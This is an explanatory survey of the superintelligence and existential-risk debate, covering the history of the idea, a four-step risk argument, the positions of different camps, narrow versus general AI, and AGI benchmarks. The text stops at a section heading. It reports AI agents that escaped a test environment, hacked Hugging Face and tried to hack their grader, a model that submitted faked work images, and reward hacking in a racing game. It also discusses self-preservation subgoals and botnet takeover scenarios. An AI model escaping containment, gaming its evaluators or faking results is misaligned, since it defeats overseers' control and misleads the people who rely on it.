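# Superintelligence and Existential Risk: What the Term Means, How It Differs from Narrow AI, and Whether It Is a Threat

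## What the debate is about

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks, including science and strategy. The companies that make the leading AI models of late 2026 discuss it as something they may soon build, and some of their executives warn that it could do damage on the scale of a whole civilization. Computer scientists and philosophers have long disputed whether such a system would threaten humanity's existence, and politicians have recently joined them. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how fast AI is improving, and partly about the likely behaviour of a machine that nobody can yet examine.

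### The basic terms

In this debate, "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals or solve problems, not consciousness. As far as anyone can tell, a chess program wins without experiencing anything, and arguments about risk don't require more general systems to experience anything either. Similarly, a system's "goals" can simply be the outcomes its behaviour reliably steers toward.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects this separation. According to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings, she argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that nothing inside a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could support experience. Even if she is right about what "general intelligence" means, a system without sentience that broke into computers or designed weapons better than any person would be just as dangerous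 as a sentient one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a person across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses a more demanding one in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks, though theorists disagree about exactly whom it must outperform.

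Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This is hard even in a simple setting. Brookings gives the example of an agent whose developers rewarded it for points in a computer racing game, assuming that a high score meant winning. The agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for alignment researchers, gives both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, put a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years in a lesser category, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A regime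 that used AI to watch and police everyone, and that nobody could ever overthrow, would qualify even if it killed no one. A superintelligence could therefore obey its owners perfectly and still bring about an existential catastrophe, if the owners were few and intended to stay in power.

### How the idea developed

The idea that machines might take over is older than the computer. The novelist Samuel Butler raised it in an 1863 essay, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Writers still argue over the version put forward by the statistician I. J. Good.

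*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make. Good was mostly hopeful, and held that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

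Good attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge kept those words when he quoted the passage in *The coming technological singularity* (1993). Others leave them out; the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends just before the condition. In almost everything they have written about the danger, later authors try to work out whether that condition can hold.

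Good's predictions have a mixed record. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are artificial neural networks. Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023.

In the following years a small group of researchers came to see Good's intelligence explosion as a danger rather than a hope. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their organisation, then the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership in 2014. He argued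 that a superintelligent system would be very hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish its goals, more or less whatever they were. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl chick to raise as a servant. One suggests working out how to tame an owl first, but the others decide to find an egg and work out the taming later. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that the book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

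On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders at Meta did not sign. The statement gives no mechanism, probability or remedy, which probably helped people who agree on little else to sign it. It is good evidence that many leading researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was. An open letter in October 2025 was far more specific. Its signers called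 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing so.

By 2026, AI laboratories were discussing superintelligence as something to plan for. In January, Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilization-level damage without speedy intervention, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman expected superintelligence within a couple of years, according to *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

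In September, Amodei (2026) called for AI development to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI itself was doing more of the work of building the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the process that drives Good's explosion. The second was an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

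OpenAI's leaders followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that it said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer discussed how to measure such limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and stated the purpose: "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

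The companies giving these warnings have commercial reasons both to give them and to avoid them. A company that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising it, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit itself. But a pause in training costs money, and firms do not usually ask governments to slow work on their best-selling products.

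### The argument in four steps

Authors present the case for existential risk in many forms. Most of them share this skeleton:

1. People can build a superintelligent system.
2. It may arrive too fast for people to correct their mistakes.
3. Its goals may conflict with human interests.
4. If they do conflict, the system could prevail.

The usual argument for step 1 is that human brains are physical objects, and no known law of physics makes them the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. Few sceptics deny this in principle, but they dispute how and when AI could surpass human thinking. In July 2025, Brookings cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general intelligence. The question covered only current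 approaches, so those respondents could still expect general intelligence from another method. Brookings also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. That judgment now looks outdated, since fourteen months later Amodei described AI's part in AI research as the main cause of the field's acceleration.

Step 2 concerns how people normally make a technology safe, which is by finding out why something failed and fixing it in the next version. If each generation of AI builds a stronger successor within, say, weeks, there is no time for diagnosis, and a flaw that did little harm in a weak system may remain in a very strong one. This is arguably the step the argument needs least. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from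 "accumulative" ones, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens a society's resilience until the society collapses. Someone who expects slow progress can answer concerns about decisive risks on that basis, but not obviously concerns about accumulative ones.

Step 3 requires only a failure of alignment, not malice, as in the case of the racing agent. The same gap between what people asked for and what they wanted could matter much more in a more capable system. According to Brookings, Bengio is also concerned that a generally intelligent system would form subgoals on the way to whatever goal it has, and that staying in operation and controlling its surroundings are useful for almost any goal. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, replies that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone builds it in.

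Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He also grants that the attack injured nobody and did minimal economic damage. The incident is therefore a real case of capable agents pursuing something other than what their developers intended, but not of a system trying to take power from people in general.

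To support step 4, proponents often compare people with other animals. People dominate stronger and faster species because of what human brains can do, and a system that outclassed those brains might have the same power over people that people have over chimpanzees. Critics answer that intelligence alone does not give a system power, which also takes money, machinery and the cooperation of others. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but humanity could recover from it, so it would not be existential by Bostrom's test. Amodei expects the potential damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards, and the dispute is over whether it could grow into a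 permanent loss of control.

### Who disputes which step

Those who expect catastrophe by default accept all four steps and think building superintelligence before solving alignment would most likely lead to human extinction. The best-known proponents of this view are MIRI and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A second camp regards the risk as serious but manageable. Its members accept the first step and think people can prevent the other three, chiefly by controlling the pace of development. Amodei, for example, believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman and Brockman take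 a similar position, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve. As Constantin pointed out, they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Calling the risk manageable is therefore partly a prediction about what companies and governments will agree to do, and most of those agreements do not exist yet.

People who see AI as a normal technology, a label from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mainly reject the second and fourth steps. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, while institutions adapt and people keep control.

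The last camp considers talk of extinction a distraction from the harm AI is already doing. Its members often object more to the priority given to the argument than to any one step in it. Brookings holds a mild form of this view. It accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems because superintelligence seems remote. It also repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That reasoning depends on the timing of step 1, so the developments of 2026 count directly against it. They don't answer critics who think present victims have the stronger moral claim no matter when superintelligence arrives. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that nobody has to choose between present and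 future harms. He argued that both need attention, since the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

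## Narrow and general AI, and where today's systems fall

The argument for existential risk begins with a system that outperforms people at almost everything. For most of AI's history, programs that outperformed people each did so in a single field. A narrow AI system is built or trained for one task, or a small family of tasks, and can't be used for anything else. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can do many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The leading systems of late 2026 are general-purpose models, though they are far better at some tasks than at others.

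### What makes a game program narrow

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied on a formula for scoring positions and a procedure for looking ahead, both built only for chess.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes Stockfish, a later champion program with an architecture very similar to Deep Blue's. Experts pick out features that matter in chess, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king, and each feature gets a weight. The program scores a position s by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, which is written v = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its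 own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line, then works backward, assuming each player will pick their own best move. It saves time by skipping any line that provably cannot change its choice. Stockfish could examine 70 million positions a second. Its chess knowledge is no use elsewhere, because features such as king safety don't apply to games without kings.

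This approach failed for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found good rules of thumb for scoring its positions. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, therefore had its program AlphaGo learn from databases of human games, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0 in 2017, as *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts.

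AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. At its centre is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the game's result. Silver and colleagues trained it in a loop:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are very bad.
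2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. These simulations yield an improved set of move probabilities, π.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.

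Step 4 reduces the quantity l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², where θ stands for the parameters. The first term grows when the forecast of the result was wrong, and the second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those produced by the simulations. The third discourages large parameters. The loop works because the network usually plays better with simulations than alone, which gives it a somewhat stronger player to imitate.

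AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, though that figure is a little misleading because 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games the whole time. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining only 80,000 positions a second.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. That is true of the learning algorithm, but the trained program was still narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not play Go. Each instance also needed the exact rules to simulate play and an unambiguous result to learn from, and few jobs outside games provide either.

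Narrow systems can still matter a great deal. AlphaFold, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It had no opponent to play against, and, as Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go*, it built on decades of laboratory work on the structures of real proteins. In CASP14, a contest for such programs, its second version scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is still narrow, because it only predicts structures from amino acid sequences.

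### One request to three systems

Suppose a courier firm wants a route for one van with forty parcels, some of which customers expect at a particular hour.

A chess engine has no way to take in a request to plan a van's route. A programmer would have to replace the board with a map, the legal moves with roads, and the scoring formula with one for fuel and lateness. The programmer would also have to remove the backward reasoning about an opponent, because route planning doesn't involve one. Only the general idea of looking ahead, which is much older than the engine, would remain.

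With AlphaZero, the programmer could keep most of the learning algorithm, but would still need a simulator that specifies where the van can go, how long each trip takes and how to score a day's route. The programmer would also have to replace self-play, perhaps with a reward for beating the program's own best route so far, and train a new network from random parameters, because the chess network's parameters would be no help. If the firm bought a second van, it might have to repeat much of this work.

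The firm could type the request into a general-purpose model and attach the list of addresses. The model could write a short program, run routing software, check the result against the delivery times and generate questions about missing constraints, such as whether the driver gets a lunch break. The model would not need to be rebuilt, but the firm would have to give it access to a map. The route might well be worse than one from dedicated routing software, or take more computing power to produce.

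### Where the breadth comes from

In a sense, a language model also starts out with a single task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports an argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that this task is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. If a passage mentions a train that left at nine and took two hours, predicting the arrival time requires addition. The training text contains recipes, legal disputes, proofs and computer code, so a model that predicts all of it well must learn something about each. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to solve problems with checkable answers.

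AlphaZero's programmers wrote its task into the code, whereas the user of a general-purpose model describes the task in words, as part of the model's input. The model can also use other software, such as a calculator, a search engine or a chess program, for tasks it does poorly.

Musser separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. He is wrong under most definitions of AGI, which also require competence, but he has a point that a system can be general and still be bad at nearly everything.

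### Measuring breadth and depth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, classify AI systems by performance and generality in a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows compare a system's performance with that of people who have the relevant skill, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The grid's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
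|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | (none) | Calculator software | Paid crowd workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
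| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the September 2023 version of ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated it Emerging overall. A year later, Salim (2024) wrote in *What is AI superintelligence?* that general systems were still far less advanced than narrow ones.

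Morris and colleagues expected concerns about existential risk to emerge mostly at the top two levels of the general column. They thought the risks from narrow systems at every level, including the superhuman ones, would come more from how people used them.

The grid's designers did not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and her co-author also objected to treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these degrees as based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

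Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing list of tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. To count as AGI under their definition, an AI must at least match the range and skill of an educated adult's thinking. They took their tests from the psychology of human intelligence. The tests cover ten domains, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, up from zero for GPT-4, and zero for storing long-term memories.

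Both models are well behind the current ones, so those scores are out of date, but the structure of the test is still useful. It was designed to find gaps in a system's abilities, and it cannot measure how far a system exceeds people. Full marks in mathematics require arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so a model that passes all five gets the same 10% as one that also proves new theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead even about gaps, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

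*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's own successor to the grid. The new framework also uses ten faculties, including social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. It would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report a profile instead of a single number. The framework is still a plan, and its example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found that good tests were lacking for faculties including learning, attention and social cognition.

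The two groups disagree about how to treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as a "contortion" when a model makes up for poor memory by rereading huge amounts of text or searching the web, because this can create an illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools. The stricter approach is more informative for comparing a model's mind with a person's, but it makes more sense to count the tools when assessing what harm a system could do, because the system could use them to cause it.

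### What AI can do in December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The largest change is in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a computer-checkable form and verified it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026),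 LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders had initially marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model solved two open problems in black hole physics, and that it put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

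Models can also handle long software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The leading laboratories also use models heavily in their own AI research.

Ordinary paid work is harder for them. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an account of the index by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic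 reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of that progress came from the software around the models. In July the agents worked with a second AI that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The best-scoring model also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. Whether the gains came from the models or the software hardly matters to a buyer, but the rise from 2.5% does not measure how much the models alone improved.

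The best agent scores 41.3%, so it still fails on more than half of the projects. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores about 21%, which is low for a model that solves nearly every problem in the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. Part of the difficulty seems to be that agents struggle to check their own work. 新智元 reports that an older model, GPT-5.5, submitted faked images of a 3D design, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the design itself. AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold, so they could not replace human judges.

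Tasks with many steps cause a similar problem. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% when partly finished tasks earned credit and 41.7% when they didn't, according to figures relayed by the software company Vellum. A person would still have to finish many of the tasks.

Carrying information forward also seems to matter. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal by exploring. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra had no creative spark and that he could do everything it did, only more slowly. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't refute his claim about Astra, since a different model found it, but it makes a lack of creativity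 seem unlikely to limit AI in general.

### "Narrow" or "jagged"?

Some authors still describe current AI as narrow. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly attributes this view to Morris and colleagues, saying they rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. The mistake is understandable, because they did give language models that rating "for a subset of tasks". But overall they classified ChatGPT as general AI, at the "Emerging AGI" level. That was in 2023, and the models have improved enormously since.

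Today's general-purpose models are not narrow by the usual definition, since the same trained model writes essays, proves theorems and edits software. A more interesting argument that they are narrow draws on the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. On this view, a general-purpose model is a very large bundle of narrow skills. That was a serious possibility when models mostly did well on problems resembling their training data, but it is much harder to maintain now. ARC-AGI-3 environments are meant to be unfamiliar, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A model has also proved a theorem that nobody had proved before, so it could not have memorised the proof. Chollet's view still has some force as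 a point about efficiency, because models train on vastly more text than any person could read.

Today's AI systems are better described as "jagged" than as narrow or general, meaning that they are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Critics correctly point out that people are not fully general either, but no mathematician who can solve almost any research problem on a hard exam is as unreliable at routine office work as these systems are.

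AI performance is also uneven on a much smaller scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises local, hard-to-predict errors, where a small change in wording or formatting turns a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. An AI's success at one task is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed at a similar task than a person's success would be.

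Nobody fully understands why this happens. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* reports an experiment in which a network had to predict an outcome that depended partly on an intermediate sum. The network learned to make the predictions but learned the sum only patchily, which explained part of its failures. Large models may have similar gaps in the intermediate steps their skills depend on, though an experiment with one artificial task can only suggest this.

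Jaggedness also means that a system can be dangerous without being superintelligent, or even matching people overall. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to engineer a pandemic, or run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid, might arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues worried about the order in which AI gains skills, for instance strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

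### What superhuman chess did and did not show

Superhuman play in one game is not evidence of general superintelligence, because people have already done parts of the job that a general system would have to do for itself, such as working out what the possible actions are and what counts as success. Bostrom did not count chess programs as superintelligent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says its authors would bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one, but it still insists that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

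The games did show that AI is not limited to human level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold as evidence for this. AlphaZero may be the clearest case. Within a day of training, it discovered the most popular human chess openings by itself and then reached a standard that no person has matched. Its training made no reference to human players, so nothing in the process slowed it down as it passed the best of them.

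Games suit AI because the result is clear and a program can easily practise millions of times. The mathematical results of 2026 extend the lesson to general-purpose models, but a computer can check a proof almost as decisively as it can recognise checkmate. Whether a client will like an animation is a matter of judgement, and feedback is slow and expensive. That may be one reason AI surpassed the best chess players decades ago but still does worse than ordinary professionals on most freelance projects.

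## How superintelligence is defined by those who expect it

A model that proves research-level theorems but fails at more than half of its freelance jobs is not superintelligent by any serious definition. People who expect superintelligence disagree about whom a system must outperform to qualify, at what, and by how much.

### Better than whom, at what, and by how much

Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass "any man however clever" at all intellectual activities, so the comparison is with the best individual at each one. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a machine that transformed physics but only equalled the best living poet. Most later authors allow some exceptions.

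Under the definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a superintelligent mind "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" could mean typical people, the most capable people or everyone working together. Bostrom was clearer in a 1998 paper, where he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom.

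In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide intelligence into prediction, which is working out what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem, provided the problem leaves room for improvement. Noughts and crosses doesn't, because people can already play it perfectly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an online introduction they wrote with several colleagues, more bluntly describes AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Those three capacities would matter most in a conflict between people and machines, which is what MIRI worries about.

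The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is close to Bostrom's wording, but a prohibition needs an enforceable boundary, and neither "significantly" nor "essentially all" provides one. A company could build a system that outperformed everyone at science and hacking, point to its poor office work, and argue that the prohibition did not yet apply.

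The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive. It defines this as a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would have to match the best surgeon on surgical judgement and the best tax lawyer on tax law. No human could meet this standard, even though it only requires equalling the experts in each field.

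For superintelligence proper, the same group does specify a margin over the best people, equal to twice the gap between them and the median professional. In chess, if the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the best player 2,850, the system would need about 3,550. The strongest chess programs have roughly that rating, though it comes from games against other programs.

Few fields have anything like chess ratings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, on which every unit would represent the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. A model that goes from 80% to 90% on a benchmark may have improved enormously or hardly at all, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. If Lewis is right, the weakest part of every definition here is by how much a superintelligence must exceed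 human ability.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom also described three ways in which a mind could get so far ahead.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Running at 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. It would still have to wait for physical processes, so a bacterial culture that took two days to grow would seem to take more than fifty years.

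A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. An example would be a scientific community many thousands of times larger than today's, with much better ways of sharing and checking its work. This form suits problems that are easy to divide into parts. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain.

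A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual comparison is with other animals. Elephants would not discover algebra even if they thought a thousand times faster, or if a million of them worked in a well-run organisation. A quality superintelligence would have abilities that people lack, just as elephants lack the ability to do algebra.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the differences might not last. In the meantime, they affect what counts as evidence. Anyone can time a model or count its copies, but recognising a mind of higher quality requires some idea of what intelligence is.

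### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a mathematical answer in 2007. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it with this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything it has observed so far.
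- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess could be one, and so could a simulated stock market.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning all those that some computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
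- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 bits and 10 bits, and so weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one would score about 0.113. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score about 0.063, because the complex environment has so little weight. The real sum has infinitely many environments, so an agent must do well in a great many of them to get a high score. The weights are essential because no agent would beat any other on an equal average over all possible tasks, a result that critics of general intelligence often cite.

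Nobody can calculate the score, partly because it is an infinite sum but more fundamentally because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that simulates an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run without producing an answer, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a sufficiently contrived language, even a bad agent could get close to the top score.

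The measure is still useful in theory. It defines an ideal agent, AIXI, whose score is the highest possible and so sets an upper limit on what any learning system could do. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a rough practical version that tested simple agents on short, randomly generated programs. But a score on a few thousand toy environments doesn't establish whether a machine is smarter than people, and no one uses the measure to rank today's models.

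### DeepMind's definition

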